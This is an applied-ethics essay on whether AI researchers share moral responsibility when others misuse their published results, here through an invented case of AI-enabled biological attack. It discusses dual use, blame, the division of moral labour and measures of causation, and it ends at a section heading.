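# Moral responsibility of AI researchers for catastrophic misuse of their results

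## What is being asked, and about whom?

The moral responsibility of AI researchers for catastrophic misuse is a topic in applied ethics about people who produce knowledge but never use it to hurt anyone themselves. If a researcher publishes a result and a stranger uses it, or a system that a company built with it, to kill on a large scale, does she share the blame? What did she owe to the people who died? Some of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb asked themselves the same questions before and after Hiroshima, and biologists have argued over them since the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Most of the topic's vocabulary comes from those two debates.

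The main term is "dual use". In security policy it once referred to technologies and materials, which export controls can stop at a border. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how concern shifted from technologies to research itself, and treats a 2004 US report on biotechnology and terrorism as marking the change. In this later sense, a dual-use result is a finding, method or tool that can serve both good and seriously harmful ends.

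That covers a great deal, since almost any knowledge can help somebody do harm. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, narrows it by saying that someone faces a dual-use problem when three conditions hold: she is deciding on a project or policy likely to create or spread scientific knowledge; people could use that knowledge in both morally desirable and morally undesirable ways; and the risk of the undesirable uses is serious enough that it is unclear whether she may go ahead. The third condition excludes the most cases. Arithmetic, for example, helps fraudsters, but nobody doubts that teaching it is permissible. Because the third condition requires only doubt about whether she may go ahead, a researcher can have a real dual-use problem and still be right to publish.

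"Misuse" also needs narrowing. For Douglas it is any morally undesirable use, and Flores-Coronado, Alanis-Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, likewise count any unethical or malicious application. For mass harm, it is better to define misuse as deliberate harmful use by someone other than the person who produced the result. This fits the distinction Miller and Selgelid (2007) draw, in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, between the original users of research and secondary users with purposes of their own. They point out that the typical researcher intends only good; her dilemma comes from what other people may do.

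### An invented case

Suppose a university researcher works on biological design models, AI models that are trained on biological data and can propose, for example, new proteins. She finds and publishes a training method that makes such models ten times cheaper to train. Medical laboratories adopt the method, and so does a company, which uses it in its own model and releases that model. Later, a small group with no link to her or the company uses the model in an attack that kills many people.

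Other people were also involved. A peer reviewer recommended her paper for publication, a funder paid for her project, and a lecturer taught machine learning to several of the company's engineers. A customer, say a small firm that designs enzymes for washing powder, has subscribed to the company's models for years. Like her, none of them wanted anyone to be harmed.

The story leaves out whether the possibility of an attack ever occurred to her and how soon another laboratory would have found the same method. A fair verdict on her may depend on both.

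The story has four roles. A researcher produces or publishes a result but does not build or release the system used to cause the harm. A developer is the organisation that builds, trains or releases that system. Misusers deliberately use it to cause harm. A sustainer keeps the field going without contributing a result that the misuse draws on. The reviewer, lecturer, funder and enzyme firm are all sustainers.

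These roles describe what someone did in relation to one result and one harm, not job titles. If the researcher had published the method while working at the company and then helped to train and release the model, she would be a researcher with respect to the paper and part of the developer with respect to the model. The peer reviewer is probably a researcher with respect to some other result.

The question can also be asked about sustainers. Douglas allows that journal editors, policymakers and even whole communities can face dual-use problems. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), written for the life sciences, treats preventing misuse as a responsibility shared by scientists, funders, publishers and educators, among others, with different roles and capacities. But sharing responsibility for prevention is very different from complicity,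 which is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that another person commits.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Two people can agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the researcher is "responsible", because the word has several meanings. To separate these meanings, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, start with the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and ask who the actor is, in what sense the actor is responsible, and for what.

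The last part, the occurrence, is easy to overlook. It may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. Publishing the method was an action, and the deaths are a consequence. If she said nothing in the paper about possible misuse, that was an omission. She is plainly responsible for publishing and perhaps for her silence, but it is an open question whether she is responsible for the deaths in any sense that matters. Two people arguing about her responsibility will make no progress if one is talking about the paper and the other about the deaths.

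Porter and colleagues allow the actor to be an individual, an institution or an AI system. An AI system can cause harm, but they hold that it cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, or legally responsible, because no legal system treats it as a legal person. So nobody in the running case can pass the blame to the model.

Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses of "responsible", adapted and slightly renamed from a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

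A person is causally responsible for an outcome if she was among its causes, whether or not she is to blame for it. She need not be the only cause or the most important one. If the company could not have afforded to train its model without the cheaper method, then the researcher is among the causes of the attack, however careful she was.

Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for something already done. Porter and colleagues divide it into attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to someone if she did it voluntarily, so that it is reasonable to ask for her reasons. She is accountable for it if she also deserves resentment or a demand for an apology. The researcher would be blameworthy if a colleague had shown her in detail how attackers could use the method and she had published immediately, without further thought, to beat a rival.

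Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. A court might order the company to compensate the victims' families but find that the researcher owed them no legal duty. Law and morality often overlap, but Miller and Selgelid insist that they are different, and add that a practice can be unethical without this meaning that the law should forbid it. A finding that the researcher broke no law would therefore not settle whether the researcher was morally responsible.

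A forward-looking duty is an obligation to prevent, reduce or repair harm. If the researcher learns that a group is preparing an attack with the company's model, she ought to warn someone, even if publishing was entirely proper. The closest category in Porter and colleagues' scheme is role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position. Forward-looking duties are broader, since a passer-by who sees smoke has a duty to raise the alarm without holding any position.

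Kelley (2006), in *Infectious Disease Research and Dual-Use Risk*, distinguishes the last sense from blame by time. After a disaster, people ask whom to hold responsible; before it, they ask whether a scientist must take precautions. Kelley thinks good intentions do not lessen this forward-looking responsibility. That seems right, because meaning well is no reason to skip a precaution that could still help, even if it may excuse what has already happened. Einstein, whom Kelley quotes, seems to have felt both kinds of responsibility when he spoke of the physicists' "feeling of responsibility, not to say guilt".

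The four are loosely connected. Causal responsibility is necessary for blame and liability, but not sufficient for either. People readily forget that it isn't sufficient. Porter and colleagues report that an NHS England document tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers hear an accusation in it. A forward-looking duty doesn't require a causal link, so a scientist who had nothing to do with the method could still be bound to speak up if she alone noticed the danger.

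### What blame requires

Philosophers usually set three conditions for blaming someone for an outcome. Porter and colleagues give a standard version, which they place in a tradition going back to Aristotle. The person must have been a cause of the outcome. She must have had control, meaning that she could practically have chosen not to be a cause. And she must have known what she was doing, or at least have been able to foresee the consequences. For accountability, Porter and colleagues also require that she fell short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people in general owe one another. Without this requirement, every surgeon who knowingly took a reasonable risk and lost the patient would be to blame.

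Each of the three can be disputed in the running case. The causal link looks strong if the model would not have existed without her method, but much weaker if the company would have paid ten times as much or waited six months for someone else to publish.

Nobody forced the researcher to publish, so she had full control over the paper, but she had no control over the company's decision to release a model or over the attackers. She easily had enough control to be blamed if blame requires only control over her own contribution, but she may not have had enough if it requires some control over the outcome. Kelley calls it an old moral question whether a person can be responsible for results that she did not intend and that were largely beyond her control, and dual-use research is a sharp instance of it.

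The knowledge condition is complicated because ignorance excuses only when it is innocent. A researcher who sees an unreasonable risk and takes it anyway is reckless, while one who fails to see a risk she should have seen is negligent, and her ignorance is itself a fault. Researchers can fail to think about dangers that they could easily have discovered. Flores-Coronado and colleagues recount how a team that used AI to design medicines discovered that its models could also generate compounds with potential as chemical weapons. "The thought had never struck us," the team wrote of such misuse, after decades of using computers to improve human health. The team members called themselves naive, but whether they were also negligent depends on what someone in their position ought to have asked.

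### Misuse, accident and loss of control

AI could contribute to a disaster without any misuse. WHO (2022) defines an accident as "an unintended occurrence that could result in harm". If a medical laboratory had used the company's model in good faith and a dangerous organism had escaped through a faulty seal, that would have been an accident. Loss of control differs from both misuse and accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It classifies these scenarios as malfunctions, separately from malicious use.

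The distinction between misuse, accident and loss of control matters for blame because each puts different people between the researcher and the harm. Misuse always involves at least one clearly guilty party, who understood what the attack would do and chose it. In an accident nobody chose the harm, so the question is who should have taken more care. In a loss of control, the immediate cause is a machine that cannot bear blame, so the question is whether the people who made it and let it run are responsible. The defence that someone else decided to cause the harm is therefore strongest for misuse. If the researcher bears some responsibility even then, the reason cannot be that nobody else is to blame.

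### Which misuses could be catastrophic?

Catastrophic misuse of AI here means misuse that causes mass death or harm on a similar scale. Few kinds of misuse could do that. Most misuse is not catastrophic, though some of it, such as fraud and faked sexual images, does serious damage to individuals.

*Catastrophic AI misuse*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks biological weapons as the main concern and treats cyberattacks chiefly as a way for attackers to gain access to other weapons. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between fast-growing capabilities and slower risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. Its first example is novices using AI maliciously, in fields including biotechnology and cybersecurity.

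The evidence on AI models' biological knowledge is strong, but the evidence on what attackers could do with the models is weaker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one OpenAI model, o3, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Uplift studies test for such help directly by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only, for example, the internet. Treaties and national security laws constrain this work, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Earlier studies found little or no effect, while a more recent one found substantial help. The recent result deserves more weight because the earlier studies were small and tested weaker models. Even with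 a model's help, an attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and skilled hands. The evidence stops at December 2025, and models have improved since.

Tools like the one in the running case already exist. Researchers have used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. One survey in the same review rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another survey, of 375 such tools, found safeguards of any kind on only 3%. An attack using a biological design model is therefore plausible, even if nobody can estimate its probability well.

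AI capabilities in cybersecurity have advanced quickly. The United Nations panel describes models in 2026 that find software flaws which had gone unnoticed for decades. Such models let defenders patch flaws, and attackers exploit them, faster than any human team could. The developers gave access only to selected organisations.

AI researchers take the danger seriously. In a 2023 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people who had published at leading AI venues about a list of worrying scenarios. For the scenario in which AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% called for "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues could not tell whether respondents thought the scenario was likely or only that it would be terrible, so the figure is not a forecast. Still, it makes it harder for anyone who published in the field after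 2023 to say that her colleagues had never heard of the idea.

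## May scientists leave the uses of their results to others?

Several famous scientists have said that scientists may leave the uses of their results to others. If they were right, the researcher in the running case would have had no duty to think about attackers before she published her training method, and it would be hard to blame her for anything.

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, wrote in 1947 that in trying to understand nature "man can dare to accept no handicaps", and that limits on what scientists may study were therefore unthinkable. Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, takes him to mean that knowledge is so valuable that society must drop its other moral claims on scientists to get it.

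J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, argued in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948) that no scientist can tell in advance what research will do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the consequences of their work, but he expected this to achieve very little. He thought a scientist's true responsibility was to "the integrity and vigor of his science". Yet his conscience was not clear, and he said in the same lecture that "the physicists have known sin".

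Oppenheimer's most quoted words on the subject come from his 1954 security clearance hearing, which Polenberg (2002) reprints in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He testified that "when you see something that is technically sweet ...", and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. Thomas Douglas takes this to imply that scientists may go ahead with such work.

In context, Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark is better evidence that scientists get carried away than that they are entitled to. He had just explained why the government committee he chaired advised unanimously, in October 1949, against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but its members did not want such a weapon to exist. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing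 considered in any light". Yet Oppenheimer could not imagine the committee taking the same tone if it had known what physicists knew by early 1951. He gave a respectable reason, that the committee would then have thought it almost hopeless to keep the bomb out of enemy hands, but "technically sweet" describes an attraction to the work rather than a judgement about the Soviet Union.

Roger Guillemin, another Nobel laureate, distinguished science from technology. When *Time* magazine ran a story about cruise missiles in its science section, he objected that such work "is not science but technology and engineering", and that the use and misuse of knowledge were "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". This distinction would excuse the researcher in the running case, who only published a method, but not Oppenheimer, who was building a weapon.

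Thomas Douglas calls the general view scientific isolationism: a scientist may decide what to study and publish without a use assessment, an attempt to judge how people are likely to use the result. He distinguishes it from scientific libertarianism, the view that the state should leave scientists free to choose their own work. The researcher already had that freedom, since no law stopped her from publishing the method or keeping it to herself, so she cannot use libertarianism to decide which to do. If isolationism is correct, she may at least leave the attackers out of her thinking.

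### Does being a scientist cancel ordinary duties?

Heather Douglas starts from everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent. For example, a person who burns the brush off a dry field without thinking about how to control the fire is to blame if it spreads. Since this duty applies to everyone, an isolationist has to explain why it does not bind scientists at work.

The role of scientist might excuse people from considering how their results are used. Most roles only add duties. A new parent, for example, owes more to the child and no less to anybody else. But a few roles take duties away. A defence lawyer who learns from a client about an earlier crime need not report it, although Heather Douglas thinks the rest of us would have to. The lawyer may keep quiet because the justice system is adversarial and gives other people the job of uncovering crime. But when a scientist ignores the dangers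 of her work, it is usually nobody else's job to look for them.

Heather Douglas thinks scientists would hate the result if society gave someone else the duty to consider how their findings might be used. Scientists make many choices during a study, such as how to adjust a method or classify doubtful data, and the published paper may not mention them. An overseer who took over the whole duty would therefore have to follow the project at every stage, with the authority to change it. That would destroy the autonomy that isolationists want to protect, so scientists have to choose between carrying the duty themselves and giving up much of their freedom.

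Her most striking example is from the atomic bomb project. Before the first test, some physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe worked through the physics and found that it could not. Nobody outside the project could have thought of the danger or ruled it out.

But Bethe was worried about an accident. The risk of misuse depends largely on facts outside the laboratory, such as whether any group wants a weapon of this kind and what it still lacks. An intelligence analyst may know far more about that than a physicist. Misusers also can't usually do much with a result until somebody publishes or shares it, so an outside reviewer could do much of the assessment at that point without supervising the whole study. Heather Douglas allows that scientists can share part of the duty, as they already do with the boards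 that review experiments on human subjects. She shows that scientists keep some of the duty, but when the danger is misuse they could probably hand over more of it, with fewer drawbacks, than she suggests.

### Four attempts to defend isolationism

Thomas Douglas first tests the strongest version of the view, which he calls full isolationism. Under this version, nobody ever has to assess the likely uses of scientific knowledge, including scientists, governments, universities and funders.

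Thomas Douglas argues against isolationism, the view that scientists may leave the uses of their results to others, by comparing knowledge with other tools. Most people think an arms manufacturer should consider what a customer is likely to do with the weapons. They think the same about a company that sells parts which occasionally end up in weapons, or cleaning chemicals from which criminals can make drugs. These companies may reply that they don't intend misuse and aren't directly responsible for it. Douglas grants that this might weaken the duty to look ahead, but few people think it removes the duty altogether. Scientific knowledge is also a tool that people can use well or badly, so isolationists need to show why it should be an exception.

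The comparison is imperfect because a chemical company can turn away one suspicious buyer and go on serving the rest, whereas a scientist can't choose who reads her published paper. That makes a use assessment less useful in one way, but it is also more urgent because she can't take the paper back.

The first defence of full isolationism, from Bridgman, is that knowledge is valuable in itself. Thomas Douglas accepts that it may be, but to justify ignoring uses, this value would have to outweigh every other. He points out that a society which believed it did would fund hospitals and schools only so far as they helped science. Heather Douglas gives a harsher example, that we would hand over our children for biochemical experiments. Nobody accepts either conclusion, so the value of knowledge must be weighed against other values.

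The second defence, from Oppenheimer's lecture, is that scientists do not know what they will discover or what other people will do with it. An isolationist might conclude that use assessments are futile. Thomas Douglas answers with a case in which there is a clear route from some piece of biology to a weapon, and good evidence that terrorists want that weapon. Misuse is surely more likely in that case than for a result with neither, so scientists can make some predictions about use, and that is better than making none.

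A more careful isolationist would say that assessments have some value but take more effort than they are worth. A full study of possible uses for every experiment would leave little time for experiments. Thomas Douglas suggests two ways to reduce the effort. Scientists could consult a specialist agency that does most of the assessment, or they could rely on rough rules, such as being more careful with research that has obvious applications in war. He adds that a government deciding whether to let its arms companies sell weapons to rebels in a civil war also faces severe uncertainty, yet few people would excuse it from considering how the rebels will use them.

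Uncertainty is also a much better excuse at the start of a project than at the end. By the time the researcher in the running case was writing her paper, she knew she had found a way to make biological models ten times cheaper to train, and she only had to ask what people might do with them.

Since full isolationism fails, Thomas Douglas turns to a more modest version, restricted isolationism, which excuses only individual researchers and research groups from thinking about how results will be used. Governments and funders would still have to think about it. Guillemin probably had something closer to this version in mind. One argument for restricted isolationism is that a single scientist who holds back a result changes nothing, because somebody else will soon publish it. Douglas doubts this and finds another argument more promising.

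### The division of moral labour

People often pursue a moral goal better by dividing the work. The philosopher John Rawls argued that a society's basic institutions should look after distributive justice, so that individuals can live their own lives within fair rules. Doctors do what is best for their own patients and leave health authorities to share out resources fairly. Thomas Douglas also mentions a shopkeeper who cuts prices to drive out a rival. Some would say the shopkeeper need not worry about ruining the rival, because a government regulates the market for the common good.

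Science could work in the same way. Expert bodies would assess how results might be used, and scientists would pursue the truth within whatever limits those bodies set. This would avoid duplicate work and leave the risks to people who understand security and ethics. One body could also assess a whole type of research at once, so that hundreds of laboratories wouldn't have to examine their projects separately. Oppenheimer's committee followed something like this principle after January 1950, when the president decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Its members had given their advice and the decision was his, so they never again raised the question of whether the policy was wise.

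One of Thomas Douglas's two replies is that a division of labour excuses scientists from considering misuse only if somebody else is actually considering it. In 2014 he found that mostly nobody was, so scientists generally couldn't excuse themselves by leaving the question to regulators. The United States had a national board that advised on the publication of risky microbiology, but ethics committees generally looked at how scientists treated their human subjects, not at how others might use the findings, and most funders didn't consider misuse either.

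His other reply would hold even if the regulators were excellent. Suppose that in one system scientists never think about how their results might be used, and in another they think about it briefly when there is a clear and severe risk of misuse that the regulators' precautions have not removed. The second system is better because this brief check might prevent a disaster and would take very little effort, since such cases are rare. Even an ideal division of labour would therefore have scientists consider the uses of their results in the worst cases.

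Isolationism is still partly right. Most scientists, most of the time, may work without wondering who will misuse their results, at least if regulators do their part. But this permission doesn't extend to scientists with a real dual-use problem, because people normally use that term only when the risk is clear and severe.

One practical difficulty is that a scientist who never considers how her results could be misused can't know whether she has one of the rare cases. The drug-design team whose AI models could also propose chemical weapons had never considered it before an invitation to a conference with a security focus led them to the discovery, as Evans (2022) notes in *When All Research Is Dual Use*. Evans quotes the researchers: "We are not trained to consider it." So every researcher in a field that could plausibly produce weapons probably has to give each project at least a moment's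 thought, if only to establish that no more is needed.

### What do scientists owe instead?

In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, which represents national science academies, issued a statement on biosecurity that academies from more than 60 countries endorsed. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the panel told scientists that a good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse. Codes of conduct for life scientists also propose that researchers routinely assess their own projects for this risk. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* compares eight such codes.

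Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, imagines a scientist who publishes a detailed method for making bacteria more dangerous, which attackers use some months later. The scientist didn't encourage them. Ehni compares him to someone who leaves a pile of stones lying about, or explains how to make stones. This is usually harmless, but if people nearby are looking for stones to throw through windows, and he should have known it, he is negligent and bears a low degree of responsibility for the damage. Ehni calls this a weak, indirect form of complicity.

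Ehni derives four duties from this: to stop some research, to look systematically for dangerous applications so as to warn of them, to inform the authorities, and to keep some results secret. He treats all four as imperfect duties in Kant's sense. Like the duty to help people in need, they bind everyone but leave room for judgement about when and how to act. That room is necessary because the duties can conflict. One scientist may have to abandon a line of research, and another may have to continue it to find a defence. A scientist can use Ehni's list to see what she should consider, but not to settle what to do in a particular case.

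He also thinks it is wrong to leave the scientist alone with the decision, because no single scientist or editor can judge the long-term risk of a terrorist attack, and even a small share of responsibility for one may be too heavy for one person to carry. He wants a joint authority of scientists and government to take over as much of the burden as it can. The scientists would contribute their technical knowledge, and the government would contribute what it knows about threats.

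Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, places far more responsibility on individual scientists. He attacks what he calls the "scientific firewall", the idea that only engineers and politicians can be to blame for how people use science. He instead borrows the three principles that govern medical research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence, and justice, which includes special protection for the vulnerable. These principles normally protect an experiment's participants, but Koepsell argues that when an experiment could endanger everyone, scientists should treat all of humanity as its subject.

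He proposes a duty of restraint for the most dangerous work. He criticizes scientists who say that somebody will make the discovery eventually, because that would justify research on anything. By his rough test for when this excuse is good enough, the research is justifiable only if L + P is greater than R, where R is the risk of the research, L is the likelihood that others will independently make and use the discovery, and P is the potential benefit of investigating it now, above all in protecting people.

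He tries the test on ice-nine, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. He sets R at 100, L at 99 and P at 0, since there is no cure. The result is 99, so by his test scientists should not work on ice-nine. For smallpox, which survives only because people kept samples, he sets R at 90, L at 70 and P at 10, and the research also fails the test.

Koepsell admits that his calculus is crude, but a worse problem than the invented numbers is that it adds L and P, so it can permit research that protects nobody. It would permit the ice-nine research, for example, if the risk were 98 instead of 100. The likelihood that others will make the discovery first is a reason to do dangerous work only if doing it now helps to defend against them. Multiplying L by P would capture this better, because research that offers no protection would always score zero.

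Koepsell wants every scientist to make this judgement personally before spreading a dangerous idea, and suggests that funders require training in ethics. But by his own account, medical researchers abused human subjects for decades although everyone knew that lying to people and hurting them was wrong, and review boards and other institutions finally began to prevent it systematically. Since conscience did not protect patients in the same room, it is unlikely to be enough to protect strangers from an attack years later.

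### Dividing the task, and who could share it in AI

In *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, Lev and Keren (2025) argue for splitting the task of dealing with misuse between scientists and others who can analyse the risks and benefits more completely and with less bias. They hold that scientists must not ignore misuse, because the benefits of science do not always outweigh the risks. Scientists are well placed to see how others might misuse their work, but they should not have to deal with the risks alone. The precautionary principle gives a scientist little guidance, and if she weighs risks against benefits, she is likely to get the answer wrong because her knowledge is limited and her judgement biased.

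The risk of bias seems to me the strongest reason for sharing the decision. A researcher deciding whether to publish is judging her own work, often with her career at stake. Oppenheimer's testimony suggests that even the pleasure of a good idea can distort her judgement.

AI has few institutions that could share researchers' responsibility for how their results are used. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) surveys the evidence on dual-use research generally and concludes that few, if any, of the people and organisations with duties are fulfilling them. Very few universities have a committee that could review a project for misuse. Some large AI conferences ask authors to discuss possible harms, so the article goes too far when it repeats a claim that self-regulation in AI does not exist. Still, authors' discussions of their own work are not independent assessments. Brenneis,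 in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that research ethics committees should take on evaluating the dual-use implications of AI work, with a review process designed for the purpose.

Publishers can help at the last stage. Under its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the academic publisher Springer may consult experts and declines papers when the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit. However, AI researchers often post their papers online before any journal has seen them. Governments tend to act even later. According to Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026), they regulate specific domains and uses, often only once a technology is circulating. Evans adds that existing oversight focuses mostly on research officials already know to be worrying, so new threats are most likely to come from fields nobody is watching.

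A general method for training models more cheaply could easily get past all of these checks. So Thomas Douglas's first reply applies to AI in 2026 much as it did to biology in 2014, and the researcher in the running case could not assume that somebody else had looked for dangers. She should at least have considered briefly whether her method could be misused, and talked to someone who knew more about biological weapons if the answer worried her. It might not have worried her, since her paper contained no recipe for a pathogen, and almost any advance that makes AI cheaper also makes it cheaper for people who would do harm with it. She could have done everything these philosophers ask and still reasonably have published.

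## Can a published result be a cause of what others do with it?

When an attack follows a researcher's paper, it is fair to blame her for the deaths only if the paper was one of their causes. That is hard to establish in AI, where every system draws on the work of many strangers.

People usually start with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test is easy to apply when only one researcher's method matters. Her paper was a cause of an attack if there would have been no model, and so no attack, without it. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, describe the but-for test as dominant in modern philosophy, law and economics, but they think it is inadequate. It fails when people together contribute more than the outcome needed, which is probably common in AI, where many groups publish overlapping improvements.

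### Five methods, any three of which were enough

A variant of the case differs only in that the company builds its model with five published training methods, A to E, by five researchers who have never met. Hers is A. Each method saves about the same amount, and any three would have brought the cost within the company's budget, but the company uses all five.

In a hypothetical case, a company needs any three of five methods, published in papers A to E, to build a model that is used in an attack. Without A, the company would still have four methods, so the attack would still happen. The same is true of each of the other papers. By the but-for test, none of the papers was a cause of the attack, although the company could not have built the model without at least three of them.

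Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, give a happier example with the same structure. Three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk, and all three lift it, though two would have been enough. No single walker's effort was necessary, so by the but-for test nobody rescued the jogger. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, finds the same fault in the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others in turn, and then nobody is responsible. (In the five-method case the other methods already exist, so it does not matter here how soon somebody else would have discovered hers.)

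The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test, the NESS test, in 1985. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Wright was building on Mackie's work and that of Hart and Honoré, who had developed a largely identical test.

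Under the test, A was a cause if it belongs to a set of things that really happened and were together enough for the attack, but would not have been enough without A. One such set contains A, B and C, the company's money and engineers, its decision to release the model, and everything the attackers did. Without A, the company has only two methods in this set and cannot afford the model, so the set is no longer enough. A was therefore a cause, even though D and E were also available, because the test requires only one such set. Any three of the five methods would have been enough for the company, so by the same reasoning B, C, D and E were causes too.

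Not every paper in the field passes the test. If the company's engineers read about a sixth method, F, but never used it, F contributed nothing to the attack, so it belongs to no such set.

Some lawyers think the NESS approach counts too many things as causes. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that looser tests allow courts to find causation where a defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the injury. A fits that description, but so do the other four methods, so anyone who denies for this reason that A was a cause must deny it of all five. Weigand's worry makes more sense when applied to liability, since a court that finds causation may then order somebody to pay. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, treats causation, legal responsibility and liability as separate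 issues. Porter and colleagues suggest using the NESS test for harms involving AI.

### One third or one fifth?

The NESS test gives only a yes or no answer, so it cannot distinguish A from a paper without which there would have been no model at all. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose measuring responsibility with a number instead. They point out that if Mr B wins an election 11–0, each voter is a cause of the victory but seems less responsible for it than if he had won 6–5, when any one of his voters could have changed the result.

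Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. In a 6–5 win, the outcome already depends on each of the winner's voters, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 win, five others must switch sides before one vote becomes decisive, so the degree is 1/6. Anything that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

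For method A, k is 2. If we remove only E, the company still has four methods and can do without A. If we also remove D, only A, B and C are left, and A becomes decisive. Its degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(2 + 1), or 1/3. Each of the other methods also gets 1/3. The five degrees add up to 5/3, so they can't be shares of a single whole.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, does divide a whole. Contributors are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each one's share is the fraction of orders in which adding it brings about the outcome. Here the third method added always does so, and each method comes third in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 1/5. Braham and van Hees distrust the Shapley value as a measure of causation because it assumes that a person's shares in two separate situations still add up when the situations are merged into one. They prefer to count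 how often each act is necessary to a sufficient set, which also gives 1/5 in this case.

The numbers diverge as the case varies, though every method passes the NESS test in every row:

| Methods used | Methods needed | Is each a but-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3 | No | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 3 | No | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | 1 | 1/5 |

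These results bear on different moral questions. Her 0 on the but-for test means that, given what the others did, she could not have saved anyone by keeping A to herself. But she passes the NESS test, so she is among the people who contributed to the deaths, and the victims' families can reasonably ask her why she published.

The 1/3 measures how close her paper came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The measure is useful for prevention because a low figure means that one researcher's restraint will achieve little unless others hold back too.

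The 1/5 share is useful for dividing a fixed bill, such as compensation for the families, among contributors who are otherwise alike. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) says that Chockler and Halpern's number is meant for comparing cases, while a Shapley share compares people within the same case. The last two rows of the table show that if the company needs all five methods instead of three, each researcher's share is still 1/5, even though she could now have stopped the attack alone.

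The measures differ more when the results are unequal. Suppose A is a breakthrough that would have been enough by itself, while without A the company would have needed any three of the other four methods. Braham and van Hees work through a committee vote with this structure. Their measure gives A 11/23 and each of the others 3/23. The Shapley value gives A 3/5 and each of the others 1/10. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all five methods 1/3, because two others always have to be removed before any one of them becomes decisive.

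Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that causation does not come in degrees. They imagine that one author of their own paper had the idea that made it possible but did almost no work, another spent the most hours on chores that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. Anyone who asks which of them contributed most has to specify whether they mean ideas, hours or words. The paper's authors recommend dropping degrees of causation and appealing directly to whatever matters for the purpose, such as how necessary someone's act was or how negligent she was. We can sensibly treat 1/3 and 1/5 this way, as correct descriptions of the researcher's place in the case that don't measure her guilt.

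### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the wider difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Thompson thinks two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, both distort the idea of responsibility. He would judge each individual by the usual conditions for blame: causation, knowledge and control.

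This works up to a point. In his later work on organisations, Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received due blame for their own mistakes, the disaster may still seem far larger than those mistakes combined. He proposes making named overseers responsible for finding and correcting faults in how an organisation works, so that if they neglect this, people will know whom to blame next time. AI research is a harder case because the five researchers have no common employer or shared plan, and it isn't clear who could appoint overseers for a whole field.

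Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers have been "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short when people act together. Elsewhere they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The attack looks like a case of fragmented responsibility. The researcher is responsible for publishing A, the company for releasing the model, and the attackers for the killing.

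### Parfit's objection to dividing by five

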